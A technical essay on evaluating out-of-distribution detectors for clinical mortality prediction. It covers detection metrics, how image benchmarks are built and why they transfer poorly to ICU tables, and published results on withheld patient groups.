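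The seven patients show the same effect. One standard way to calculate the AUPR is to average the precision at each of the three OOD patients, which gives (1 + 2/3 + 1/2)/3 = 0.72. With ten copies of every ID patient, the AUC-ROC would stay at 0.67 but the AUPR would fall to 0.42. The AUPR also changes if ID examples count as the positives, so a paper has to specify which class is positive.

### FPR95, which has two opposite meanings

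Another common measure, FPR95, uses one point on the ROC curve. It is the share of ID examples wrongly flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the OOD examples. Lower is better, and a useless detector scores 95%. With only three OOD patients, catching 95% means catching all three, which requires a threshold of 0.04. That threshold also flags three of the four ID patients, so the FPR95 is 75%.

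Azizmalayeri and colleagues use this definition, as does the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025). But *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ID examples as the positives, so its FPR at 95% is the share of OOD examples that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID examples. The welding study *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) does the same. In the seven-patient example, the detector has to accept all four ID patients to reach 95%. It then also accepts two of the three OOD patients, those at 0.04 and 0.30, so the FPR is 67% instead of 75%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that both versions have the same name and that some papers don't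 state which group is positive.

A hospital can use its own records to find the threshold that accepts 95% of its ordinary patients, but it needs examples of OOD patients to find the threshold that catches 95% of them.

### Setting a threshold without OOD data

To flag 5% of ordinary patients, one would set the threshold at about the 161st-highest novelty score among the 3,222 stays that Meijerink and colleagues used for validation. One could then check on the test set whether the rate holds for other patients. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models pretrained for tables, also sets its threshold from calibration data, and its main measure is the share of shifted data detected at a 5% false alarm rate.

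*DSDE* (2024) describes the same idea as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the new input comes from the training distribution, and the p-value is the share of ID examples that look at least as unfamiliar. In the small example, a new patient with a novelty score of 0.30 gets a p-value of 0.25, because one of the four ID patients scored higher. A low p-value means that the score is rare among ID patients, but not that the patient is probably OOD, because that also depends on how common OOD patients are.

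Fixing the false alarm rate does not determine the miss rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, for CIFAR-10 images, each with one threshold that flagged 5% of the ID images. ODIN adjusts the maximum softmax probability by changing the temperature and slightly perturbing the input. SNGP uses a specially trained network meant to preserve distances between inputs.

| OOD images | ODIN: AUC-ROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUC-ROC | SNGP: missed |
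|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 99.11% | 4.30% | 97.38% | 14.11% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89% | 11.40% | 99.09% | 5.02% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.90% | 50.92% | 99.06% | 4.95% |

With the same threshold, ODIN missed about one in 23 of the object photographs and half of the house numbers. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose its threshold using a separate set of OOD images, CIFAR-100, it missed only 17.00% of the house numbers but flagged 19.56% of the ID images. They recommend choosing the threshold on ID data or on separate OOD data, and keeping it fixed across all the OOD sets in the evaluation. Many benchmarks instead set a new threshold for each OOD set, which nobody could do in practice.

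They also object that the AUC-ROC ignores how far apart the two groups are. A detector that gives every ID patient 0.50 and every OOD patient 0.51 has a perfect score, but a tiny error in the threshold would ruin it. Their alternative, the AUTC, plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and averages the two areas (lower is better). For scores between 0 and 1, this works out to

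$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\text{mean OOD score} - \text{mean ID score})}{2}$$

which is 0.44 for the seven patients. The complaint is fair, but the remedy has its own problem, as the three researchers acknowledge: it changes when someone rescales the scores, as temperature scaling does. Reporting the miss rate at a threshold fixed in advance seems more useful.

### The chosen OOD set decides which detector is best

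The AUC-ROC always describes a detector together with a particular OOD set. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why no score can be best for all of them. If $p_{ood}(x)$ and $p_{id}(x)$ are the probability densities of an input $x$ in the two groups, the best possible score is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{ood}(x)}{p_{id}(x)}$$

At any false alarm rate, no score detects more OOD examples than the likelihood ratio of the OOD density $p_{ood}$ to the in-distribution density. Because this ratio depends on $p_{ood}$, changing the OOD set generally changes the best detector.

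Suppose a detector uses only heart rate. ID patients average 85 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 15. One OOD group averages 130 and another averages 40, both with the same standard deviation. The best novelty score for the fast group is the heart rate itself, which has an AUC-ROC of 0.98 on that group but only 0.02 on the slow group. Using the distance from 85 instead gives 0.97 on both, so it detects the slow group with only a small loss on the fast one. On a benchmark with only fast heart rates, the plain heart rate would still rank first.

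Detectors can rank similarly on different OOD sets. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images, and the rankings for near-OOD and far-OOD images had a correlation of 0.92. But all the OOD sets were images, so this is weak evidence that the rankings would hold for data from a faulty sensor or patients with a new disease.

### Hard ID patients count as false alarms

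Ordinary patients who are hard to classify also get low maximum softmax probabilities, which lowers the AUC-ROC. In the small example, removing the ID patient with a score of 0.40 raises the AUC-ROC from 8/12 (0.67) to 7/9 (0.78), although the detector hasn't changed.

In mortality prediction, the resulting false alarms are likely to be very sick patients, whose predicted risk is near 50%. Meijerink and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented data in which one class is rare. Rejecting the points with the highest entropy removed a large fraction of the rare class.

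A doctor might be glad to have those patients flagged, since the model's prediction is unreliable for them, but the AUC-ROC for detection doesn't count this as a success. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, therefore also measures whether prediction errors shrink when the model abstains on the inputs with the highest novelty scores. On this measure, abstaining at random scores 0 and abstaining on the largest errors first scores 1. The detectors' AUC-ROCs were close to chance on average, but every detector in this comparison had a median abstention score above 0, and the weakest averaged 0.14.

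## What image benchmarks assume and clinical tables lack

To build an image benchmark, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and take their OOD examples from other datasets whose classes are not among its labels. *OpenOOD* (2022) describes this as the common practice, and Krumpl and colleagues still worked this way in 2026. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, give a careful version of the recipe for CIFAR-10:

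1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 training images, which show ten kinds of object.
2. Keep 9,000 of the 10,000 test images as ID examples and use the other 1,000 for tuning.
3. For near-OOD examples, take pictures of other objects from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For far-OOD examples, take handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.
4. Remove any picture that belongs to one of the ten classes after all. This cost Tiny ImageNet 1,203 pictures and the scene collection 1,305.
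5. Run the classifier on everything and compute the AUC-ROC for each OOD set.

The maximum softmax probability averages 88.03% on the near-OOD sets and 90.73% on the far-OOD sets.

The pictures come in different sizes, so Hendrycks and Gimpel resized them when necessary. They also turned CIFAR-10 photographs black and white so that a digit classifier could take them. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses two popular OOD sets, made by shrinking Tiny ImageNet and LSUN pictures to 32 × 32 pixels.

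Resizing an image can leave traces unrelated to its content. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) warns that these traces make detectors look better than they are, and reports unusually low error rates with the crudest resizing method. Zhang and colleagues left the shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet out of their benchmark for this reason.

### What the recipe takes for granted

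Any picture can be resized to fit any image classifier, because it is still a grid of pixels afterwards. No similar operation fits a table to a model trained on different columns. Meijerink and colleagues ran some of their experiments on a second table, which describes bank customers in 13 columns. They had to train separate models for it, because a model trained on their patient data requires 714 columns about a patient.

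Two hospitals' tables have more in common, but researchers still have to match the columns by hand, and columns that look alike may record slightly different things. Ulmer and colleagues paired MIMIC-III's "Diastolic blood pressure" with eICU's "Invasive BP Diastolic", which is a reading from a catheter inside an artery. If the MIMIC-III column also contains readings from an arm cuff, a detector could pick up the difference in equipment, much as an image detector can pick up traces of resizing.

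The recipe also needs inputs from new classes, and there are none when a model predicts death or survival. A photograph of a bottle has no correct label in a classifier of airplanes and trucks, so high confidence is always a mistake. But a patient with a new disease still either dies or survives, so a confident prediction may be right, even though the detection AUC-ROC counts that confidence as a failure.

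Image benchmarks also assume that OOD examples look different from the training data. Zhang and colleagues build this into their formal definition, in which a distribution is OOD, roughly, only if nearly all of its examples fall where the training distribution has almost none. Groups of patients rarely meet this standard. Ulmer and colleagues found that some of their groups were interspersed with the rest of the population, even though they differed from it significantly in many columns.

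Statistical significance is a weak guide to how well a detector can separate two groups of patients. Suppose the average heart rate is 85 in one group and 88 in the other, with a standard deviation of 15 in both. With 2,000 patients per group, the difference would be highly significant in a t-test, but the best possible detector based on heart rate would have an AUC-ROC of only 0.56. Many small differences could add up to a large one if they were independent, but the columns of these tables contain much of the same information.

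Pixel values have a fixed range, while a laboratory value can be in the wrong unit. Some countries report glucose in mmol/L and others in mg/dL, and the mg/dL number is about 18 times the mmol/L number. Suppose the training patients average 140 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 50. A normal reading of 6 mmol/L, entered without conversion, is 2.7 standard deviations below average. It looks like dangerously low blood sugar, which a real patient could have. The opposite mistake, a reading of 108 mg/dL in a column of mmol/L, is 36 standard deviations above average. A simple range check would catch the second error but could easily miss the first.

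A model may also be confident about an impossible value because of a trend it has learned. In an example from Meijerink and colleagues, a model that has learned that risk rises with temperature will predict an extremely high risk for a body temperature of 100 °C. They consider this reasonable behavior for a risk model and suggest that checks on the data before prediction could deal with such values. Those checks seem right for impossible numbers, but they would not catch the glucose reading of 6.

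Finally, every pixel in an image is the same kind of number, whereas a clinical table mixes continuous measurements with short scales, such as the Glasgow coma scale, and categories, such as the type of admission. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) explain that this mix is awkward for detectors that estimate how common an input is, because many of them assume continuous data. Pixel values are whole numbers, but software can convert them to a continuous scale. Categories without a natural order, such as "surgical" and "medical", can't be converted in the same way because there are no values between them.

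Clinical tables also have missing values, unlike images, because a ward doesn't run every test on every patient. Filling the gaps with column averages moves a row toward the center of the training data, so a patient with fewer test results can look more familiar to the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues avoided this by leaving such patients out, so their benchmark can't show how a detector treats them.

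### When the classes are death and survival

The two outcomes in mortality prediction overlap and are unbalanced. As a result, an ordinary patient with a 45% predicted risk of death gets a maximum softmax probability of only 0.55, while a patient unlike those in the training data gets 0.98 if the model predicts a 2% risk.

For any patient with a predicted risk of death below 50%, the novelty score (1 minus the maximum softmax probability) equals that predicted risk. Most patients in such a table should fall in that range. The detection AUC-ROC is then roughly the chance that a random OOD patient has a higher predicted risk than a random ID patient. A group of low-risk surgical patients would therefore give an AUC-ROC below 0.5 however unfamiliar they were, while a group of very sick patients would give one above 0.5 even if the training data contained thousands like them.

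Developers often respond to the imbalance with class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count for more during training. Suppose the weights give deaths and survivals equal influence overall. If the model otherwise learns the same thing, this multiplies the predicted odds of death by 0.8677/0.1323, or 6.56. For three invented patients, the effect is:

| Patient | Risk of death | MSP | Output after weighting | MSP after weighting |
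|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, very sick | 45% | 0.55 | 84% | 0.84 |
| Ordinary, average risk | 13% | 0.87 | 49% | 0.51 |
| Unfamiliar | 2% | 0.98 | 12% | 0.88 |

With weighting, the very sick patient now looks familiar, and the patient with average risk looks the most suspicious of the three. The unfamiliar patient has the highest score with or without weighting, so no threshold could flag this patient without also flagging the two ordinary ones.

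Weighting does help with a different task. Meijerink and colleagues removed the patients with the most uncertain predictions and measured how well the models predicted death among the rest. Without weighting, the AUC-ROC fell as they removed more patients, because nearly all of the most confident predictions were for survivors. With weighting, the confident predictions covered both outcomes more evenly, and the AUC-ROC rose.

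The weighted outputs no longer matched real risks, so the researchers recalibrated them by fitting a slope and an intercept on validation data. This reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk to about two percentage points. Like the intercept correction described earlier, this step can change which patients look suspicious.

Imbalance also affects detectors that ignore the outcome and only estimate how common a record is. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that such a detector can mistake the rarer class for OOD data. In a mortality table, the rarer class would be the patients who die, and they are an essential part of the training distribution. Fitting one detector per outcome doesn't help, because choosing the right detector would require knowing whether the patient will die.

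### Three substitutes for a second dataset

Meijerink and colleagues could not test the model on pictures of unrelated things, so they simulated events that could plausibly happen in a hospital by withholding patient groups and corrupting values. Ulmer and colleagues used both tests and added a third, with records from other hospitals.

| Test | ID examples | OOD examples | Event it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
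| Withheld group | Test patients outside the group | Patients in the group, none of whom were in the training data | A ward starts admitting a new kind of patient |
| Corrupted values | Test patients | The same patients with one column multiplied | A faulty sensor, a software bug or a typing error |
| Other hospitals | Test patients from one collection | Patients from the other collection | A hospital adopts a model built elsewhere |

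Meijerink and colleagues withheld patients by diagnosis, ethnicity, gender and type of admission (planned or emergency). Ulmer and colleagues chose similar groups with the help of medical professionals, including patients with epilepsy, kidney failure or thyroid disorders, and also tested newborns.

This is the closest of the three tests to the COVID-19 scenario, but a withheld disease can differ much less from the training data than a new disease would. The diagnosis codes are assigned at the end of the hospital stay, and a patient with a thyroid code may have needed intensive care for some other reason, so the first 48 hours of data may show little sign of the thyroid disorder. The withheld patients also come from the same hospital or hospitals as the other patients, so the test doesn't cover changes in equipment and record-keeping.

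Each withheld group requires a new model, because the old one was trained on those patients. Withholding a large group, such as all emergency admissions, may also produce a rather different model, so the results for two groups come from somewhat different classifiers. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest using patients whom the study's entry criteria already excluded, so that one trained detector can be tested on every group.

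They tried this with records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam. The in-distribution data came from patients' last day in the unit, and the out-of-distribution data from patients with more days to go. Patients further from discharge should generally look less like patients about to leave, so the right order of the patients is known in advance. They also tested on COVID-19 patients from the same unit, which is better than withholding a familiar disease and treating it as new.

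Researchers have to check that no column directly identifies the held-out group. If they train only on patients over 70 and leave age in the table, a range check on that column will find every younger patient. In the Amsterdam test with ventilated patients, no column stated directly whether a patient was on a ventilator, so the detectors had to rely on the other measurements.

**Corrupted values.** In this test, researchers multiply a randomly chosen column by a constant for every test patient, then compare the altered rows with the originals. Both sets of rows contain the same patients, so any difference in the scores must come from the corruption. None of the other tests controls for differences between patients so well. Meijerink and colleagues repeated the test for 30 columns, with factors that included 10 and 1,000. Ulmer and colleagues used 100 columns and factors from 10 to 10,000.

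The corruption is also less realistic. A nurse who types a heart rate of 850 instead of 85 changes the patient's maximum, mean, standard deviation and skew together, often in several time windows. The test changes only one of those columns. It can create a patient whose average heart rate is 850 and whose highest is 120, a combination no typing error could produce. It also omits faults that leave plausible numbers, such as a sensor stuck at 80 or two patients' results swapped.

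Some corrupted rows may hardly change. If researchers multiply values that they have already standardized, an average value of 0 stays at 0. With a bell-shaped column and a factor of 10, about 16% of patients would still be within two standard deviations of the average, so a detector could reasonably miss them.

Ulmer and colleagues also tested records from other hospitals. They trained models on MIMIC-III and used eICU patients as OOD data, then did the reverse. The two datasets barely overlapped when plotted in the same feature space. This test comes closer to the conditions of an image benchmark than either of the others.

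But it's unclear why the two collections differ so much. Both describe adults in American intensive care units, so it would be surprising if the patients had almost nothing in common. Some of the gap may come from how hospitals record their data, and some from how researchers process it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, for example, used one team's software to prepare eICU and another team's to prepare MIMIC-IV, so a detector that separates the two collections perfectly might mostly be picking up differences in how the software processed the data.

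A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere already knows that its patients come from a different hospital than the training data. It wants to know which of them the model is likely to misjudge, and an AUC-ROC for the whole collection doesn't identify those patients. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations on tables either split the rows at random or treated a new patient group as OOD. None of them required a detector to accept new patients while rejecting a class it had not seen.

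The usual labels for these tests can be circular too. If data are labelled far-OOD because they are easier to detect, detectors will do better on far-OOD data because of how it was labelled. Azizmalayeri and colleagues call another hospital's patients far-OOD because they appear easier to detect than groups from the same collection. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not say which OOD pictures were close to them in meaning, so they also sorted the OOD sets by how well detectors did on each.

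### Are tables really the problem?

One could argue that images are not a special case and that the method works on some data and not on others. Hendrycks and Gimpel would probably agree in part. They tested text and speech as well as images, and they asked later researchers to do the same because "vision-only demonstrations may not transfer well" to other datasets. Their newsgroup experiment resembles the test with withheld patient groups, except that the withheld topics were classes, so the classifier had no correct label to choose.

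Medical images offer a way to check how much of the difficulty is specific to tables. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors, which need only an already trained classifier, on three benchmarks built from 14 medical image datasets. In the first, the classifier distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue. In the second, it names the instrument visible during gallbladder surgery. The third has only two classes, brain scans of healthy people and brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease.

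The table compares their near-OOD averages with the near-OOD results that Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet.

| Detector | ImageNet, near-OOD | Medical images, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17% | 57.57% |
| MSP | 76.02% | 53.19% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 80.74% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 71.58% |
| MDS | 55.44% | 78.61% |
| MDSEns | 49.67% | 96.14% |

ASH, which simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score from the logits, leads this group on ImageNet but does poorly on medical images. MDS, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training classes, rises from near chance on ImageNet to third place on medical images. ViM combines activations with logits. The ImageNet results would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a detector for a hospital.

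The 96.14% for MDSEns calls for some caution. This detector combines distances from many layers of the network and sets their weights using OOD examples, which a hospital may not have. Gutbrod and colleagues call its results potentially misleading. It was nearly perfect on cells from another species photographed with another scanner, but much worse when only the cell type changed, so it seems to detect mostly changes of scanner.

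The surgical images also show another form of the 2% patient's problem. When the classifier labeled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79.07% on ID images and 94.04% on images of robotic surgery in pigs. It had apparently learned to use "grasper" for instruments that clearly belonged to no other class. Detectors based on the classifier's outputs averaged an AUC-ROC of 33.71% on the pig images.

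The objection is partly right, because confidence can fail badly on images too. These images have a shared format and a bounded range of pixel values, so missing columns and impossible laboratory results cannot fully explain the failures on tables. Gutbrod and colleagues leave the exact reasons to future work, but suggest that medical images vary less than natural ones and that medical classifiers usually have few classes. Both would apply to many clinical tables. The softmax score can also work well on medical images, as it did in *MARVEL*.

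Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID and think a good system should recognize the dog. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag such changes, because medical training data are often scarce and the classifier may perform poorly on images from a new scanner. The second view suits a mortality model better, because under the first no patient would count as OOD.

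### Why thousands of outlier tables do not settle the matter

Tables also have large benchmarks. *MACRODATA* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,446 datasets for outlier detection, compared with 57 in the previous standard collection. Of these, 790 contain real anomalies such as fraud or equipment failure, 856 come from ordinary classification tasks, and 800 are synthetic. It seems to be the kind of benchmark that clinical researchers lack.

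An outlier is an unusual example and need not come from a new distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also draws this distinction. A patient with a very rare disease is an outlier even if the training data contain three others with the same disease. Conversely, a hundred patients from a new hospital can all be OOD in the sense of Ulmer and colleagues even when none has an unusual record.

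The tests are also set up differently. For each dataset, Ding and colleagues train the detector on half of the normal rows, then test how well it separates the other half from the anomalies. They don't train a classifier to tell ID classes apart, so there is no maximum softmax probability to evaluate. The benchmark can help someone choose a separate detector to run beside a mortality model, but it can't show whether the mortality model's own confidence is a useful warning.

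In the 856 classification datasets, Ding and colleagues treat the largest class as normal and sample outliers from the remaining classes, so that outliers make up between 5% and 20% of the data. Applied to MIMIC-III, this procedure would label survivors as normal and patients who died as outliers. A high score would then show that a detector can predict deaths, not that it can recognize patients from outside the training distribution.

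Ding and colleagues select and prepare their datasets in ways that remove much of what makes clinical tables hard. For the real-world datasets, they drop rows with missing values, and in the anomaly collection they also drop categorical columns other than the one that supplies the labels. They keep a dataset only if a classifier trained with the labels can separate normal rows from anomalies with an AUC-ROC of at least 60%. This requirement is sensible for a benchmark, since we learn little from a task that no method can do, but it would also exclude any group of patients who differ from the rest as slightly as the two groups with heart rates of 85 and 88.

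## Patient groups left out of training

Researchers can't test a mortality model on a disease that doesn't exist yet, so they train a new model without a known group of patients and check whether its confidence separates that group from the ordinary test patients. They can also compute a second AUC-ROC, for predicting death within the left-out group, to check whether the model performs poorly enough there to need a warning.

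### Results from 2020 to 2023

Meijerink and colleagues left 13 patient groups in MIMIC-III out of training, ranging from 319 stays with pancreatic disorders to 18,299 emergency or urgent admissions. They computed each patient's score from the average of several predictions rather than from a single network's output. Emergency patients were the easiest to detect, while elective (planned) admissions were scored as more familiar than the ordinary test patients. The other groups had AUC-ROCs close to 0.5, about what chance would give.

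Ulmer and colleagues ran the test later in 2020 and included single networks, which they scored by maximum softmax probability and by entropy. These two scores give equivalent rankings when there are only two classes. In MIMIC-III, the scores detected only newborns. In eICU, where the researchers couldn't find enough newborns to test, the scores detected none of the groups.

The table describes some of the MIMIC-III groups. The numbers of stays and death rates come from Meijerink and colleagues, who used the same adult cohort, and the other two columns come from Ulmer and colleagues. "Columns that differ" is the share of the 588 columns whose average in the group differed significantly from the average in the remaining training patients (t-test, p < 0.01). The last column shows how well a single network predicted deaths in a group it had not trained on. For comparison, the ordinary network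 scored 0.85 on the whole cohort.

| Group left out | Stays | Died | Columns that differ | AUC-ROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent | 18,299 | 14.8% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Elective | 2,840 | 3.4% | 64% | 0.88 |
| Acute or unspecified kidney failure | 4,275 | 21.7% | 57% | 0.78 |
| Thyroid disorders | 1,729 | 13.5% | 39% | 0.81 |
| Black patients | 2,016 | 9.2% | 51% | 0.84 |
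| Men | 11,629 | 13.0% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Newborns | – | – | 70% | 0.35 |

Detecting the newborns was fairly easy, since the cohort has a minimum age of 18 and a simple age check would catch every one of them. Their vital signs may also explain the network's low confidence. A healthy newborn's fast heart rate and low blood pressure could mean shock in an adult, so the network may have predicted a higher risk for newborns than for most adults. Its AUC-ROC for newborns was only 0.35, which means that a newborn who survived usually had a higher predicted risk than one who died.

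Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead split eICU and MIMIC-IV by patient group, training on one group and treating everyone else in the same dataset as OOD. They compared three kinds of network: a plain one (MLP), one with shortcut connections between layers (ResNet), and the FT-Transformer, which uses attention to relate the columns to one another. The table gives the AUC-ROC of the maximum softmax probability for each split.

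| Collection | ID patients (all others are OOD) | MLP | ResNet | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | White | 47.1% | 51.3% | 48.4% |
| eICU | African American | 56.8% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| eICU | Older than 70 | 46.3% | 47.1% | 48.1% |
| eICU | Women | 52.2% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | First treated in the cardiovascular unit | 66.0% | 65.0% | 77.6% |
| MIMIC-IV | Surgical, admitted the same day | 57.2% | 55.2% | 62.6% |
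| MIMIC-IV | Older than 70 | 52.4% | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| MIMIC-IV | Women | 47.1% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

These are the figures in the 2023 preprint. Azizmalayeri and colleagues published the study in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2025.

Only the split by care unit gives a result that might be useful, with the transformer's 77.6% close to the 79.7% of the best detector in the study. A detector with an AUC-ROC slightly above chance is of very little use for flagging unusual patients. In the split by admission type, setting the plain network's threshold to catch 95% of the OOD patients also flags 92.3% of the ordinary ones, compared with 95% for a random score.

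### The score follows predicted risk

For most patients the novelty score is the predicted risk of death, so much of this pattern could arise even if the score carried no information about how unfamiliar a patient is.

Every stay in the MIMIC-III cohort is either an emergency or an elective admission, so either group can be left out of training. Comparing the two cases helps to tell risk from unfamiliarity. A good measure of unfamiliarity should exceed 0.5 whichever group is left out, but a measure of risk should exceed it only when the sicker group is left out. The results of Meijerink and colleagues look like those of a measure of risk. They were above 0.5 for emergency patients, of whom 14.8% died, and below 0.5 for elective patients, of whom 3.4% died.

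White patients make up most of eICU, so its two ethnicity splits nearly swap the training group and the group left out. The plain network's AUC-ROC was 47.1% when it trained on white patients and 56.8% when it trained on African American patients. The transformer's AUC-ROC also went from below 50% to above it, while the ResNet's was just above 50% both times. This would make sense if African American patients had lower predicted risks than the rest. I have no death rates by ethnicity for eICU, but in MIMIC-III, 9.2% of Black patients died, compared with 12.9% of white patients.

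In the two splits with the highest MIMIC-IV results, the ID group was probably at lower risk than everyone else, which may explain both results. A cardiovascular unit treats many people after planned heart operations, and patients who arrive on the day of their surgery are also planned admissions. Risk explains the age results less well. Patients aged 70 and under should be at lower risk than older ones, which would put the AUC-ROC below 50%. It was below 50% in eICU but slightly above in MIMIC-IV.

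### Why a t-test finds differences that the score misses

The share of differing columns can't fully explain which patient groups are detected. Ulmer and colleagues point out that newborns had the highest share in MIMIC-III, but elective admissions in eICU differed in 81% of columns and still went undetected. When the researchers plotted the eICU patients in two dimensions, the elective patients were scattered among the others.

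Many of the differences found by the t-test may also be too small to help a detector. With the 965 MIMIC-III stays that involve epilepsy or convulsions, the t-test finds a difference in a column if the averages differ by about 0.09 standard deviations. If the column's values follow a bell curve, the best detector using that column alone would have an AUC-ROC of 0.52. The groups of men and women are much larger, so a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is enough, which corresponds to an AUC-ROC of 0.51.

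The share of differing columns also counts the same difference many times, because each clinical variable fills 42 columns. The epilepsy group differed in 40% of columns, but fewer than six variables could account for that if all of their columns differed and no others did.

Even a large difference has no effect on the maximum softmax probability unless it changes the prediction. Logistic regression, the simplest of the models that Ulmer and colleagues tested, computes the logit difference between death and survival as a weighted sum of the columns:

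$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{588}x_{588} + b$$

If a group's average in column $i$ differs from that of the training patients by $\delta_i$, its average $z$ differs by

$$w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_{588}\delta_{588}$$

This sum can be zero even if every $\delta_i$ is large. Suppose a model uses only heart rate, with a weight of 0.6, and blood pressure, with a weight of −0.6, both measured in standard deviations. A new group averages half a standard deviation higher on both. The two effects cancel, so the distribution of $z$ does not change and the detection AUC-ROC is exactly 0.5. If the two columns are independent and normally distributed, a detector that added them would reach 0.69.

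A neural network combines the columns in a more complicated way, but training still doesn't require it to preserve differences that don't help predict death. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates this with a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. Dogs and cats look different, but the network was never trained to distinguish them, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances between those features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUC-ROC of only 0.537.

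The classifier does not cause every failure, however. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested 24 detectors on the age split in eICU, and none exceeded 51.7%, including those that work directly on the columns. They suggest that such groups may overlap heavily with the ID patients, in which case no detector could do well.

### When a missing warning does no harm

Meijerink and colleagues argue that high confidence in an unfamiliar group may not matter if the model predicts well for that group. Their best example is elective admissions. In the later study, a network trained only on emergency patients predicted deaths among elective patients with an AUC-ROC of 0.88, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.85 on the whole cohort. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged all of these elective patients and cast doubt on some of the model's best predictions. The AUC-ROC was also close to 0.85 for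 men and for Black patients, so it's hard to see what a warning would have achieved for those groups.

But AUC-ROC only measures ranking, so a good score doesn't show that the predictions are safe to use. A model trained on emergency patients could double the predicted odds of death for every elective patient and still score 0.88. Showing that the predictions are safe would also require checking that the predicted risks match the death rate. AUC-ROCs are also hard to compare between groups, because patients with similar risks are hard to rank even for an excellent model. This may partly explain the 0.78 for kidney failure. It would be fairer to compare that score with the score of a model that had also trained on kidney patients.

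Ulmer and colleagues give emergency admissions as the counterexample. Most of their models, trained without these patients, predicted deaths among them with an AUC-ROC of 0.71 to 0.74. The ordinary network reached 0.85 on the full cohort, 87% of which is emergency patients, so their deaths are not especially hard to predict for a model that has trained on them. Yet the detectors were barely better than guessing at recognizing these patients as out-of-distribution.

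That near-chance result is worrying because the model may be underestimating emergency patients' risk of death, as well as failing to flag them as out-of-distribution. Emergency patients die more than four times as often as elective ones, so a model that estimated their risks correctly would be less confident about them, and the detection AUC-ROC would be well above 0.5. If it is near 0.5 because the two groups get similar predicted risks, the model predicts that about 3% or 4% of emergency patients will die, when the true figure is 15%.

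Removing 87% of the patients leaves very little to train on, which weakens the example. The 2,840 elective stays include only about 97 deaths, and roughly 68 of those would be in the training set, while the table has 588 columns. In eICU, where the emergency group was only 2.79% of the cohort, models trained without it still predicted its deaths with an AUC-ROC of about 0.82, close to the usual 0.84. The poor predictions in MIMIC-III may therefore come largely from a shortage of data. A doctor would want a warning whatever the cause, but a detection AUC-ROC only compares one group with another, so it can't reveal a model that is poor for everybody.

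Meijerink and colleagues used the same cohort and found emergency patients the easiest group to detect, which is also odd. This may be because they used class weighting. For a model trained on elective patients, weighting moves the point of lowest confidence from a risk of 50% to about 3.4%, which could change the ranking completely.

Meijerink and colleagues saw higher uncertainty in patient groups where predictions were worse, and they consider this probably the most important property. I would be careful with that pattern, since severe illness could cause both the higher uncertainty and the worse predictions. Very sick patients have risks nearer 50%, and they may also be harder to rank.

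### Different data or worse predictions

Behind these examples is a dispute about what a detector is for. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it should catch wrong predictions, and that looking for unfamiliar data is only a proxy for this. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

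Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one. They call the task of finding inputs outside this set out-of-model-scope detection.

One example is a classifier that labels 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Brightening the images lowers its accuracy to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% as the effect gets stronger. It isn't obvious at what point the images become OOD. Suppose the mildest brightening counts as OOD, and the test set has 10,000 original images and 10,000 mildly brightened ones. A perfect OOD detector would flag all the brightened images, including the 8,040 that the classifier got right, and would miss all 630 errors on the originals.

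Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors on 27 OOD datasets with two networks each. They conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the best detector of errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the argument and widens the scope to inputs on which the model is "acceptably accurate".

Li and colleagues also criticize the usual detectors, but they conclude instead that a detector should identify whether an input comes from a new distribution. In their view, the near-chance results for patient groups are failures even if the predictions were good.

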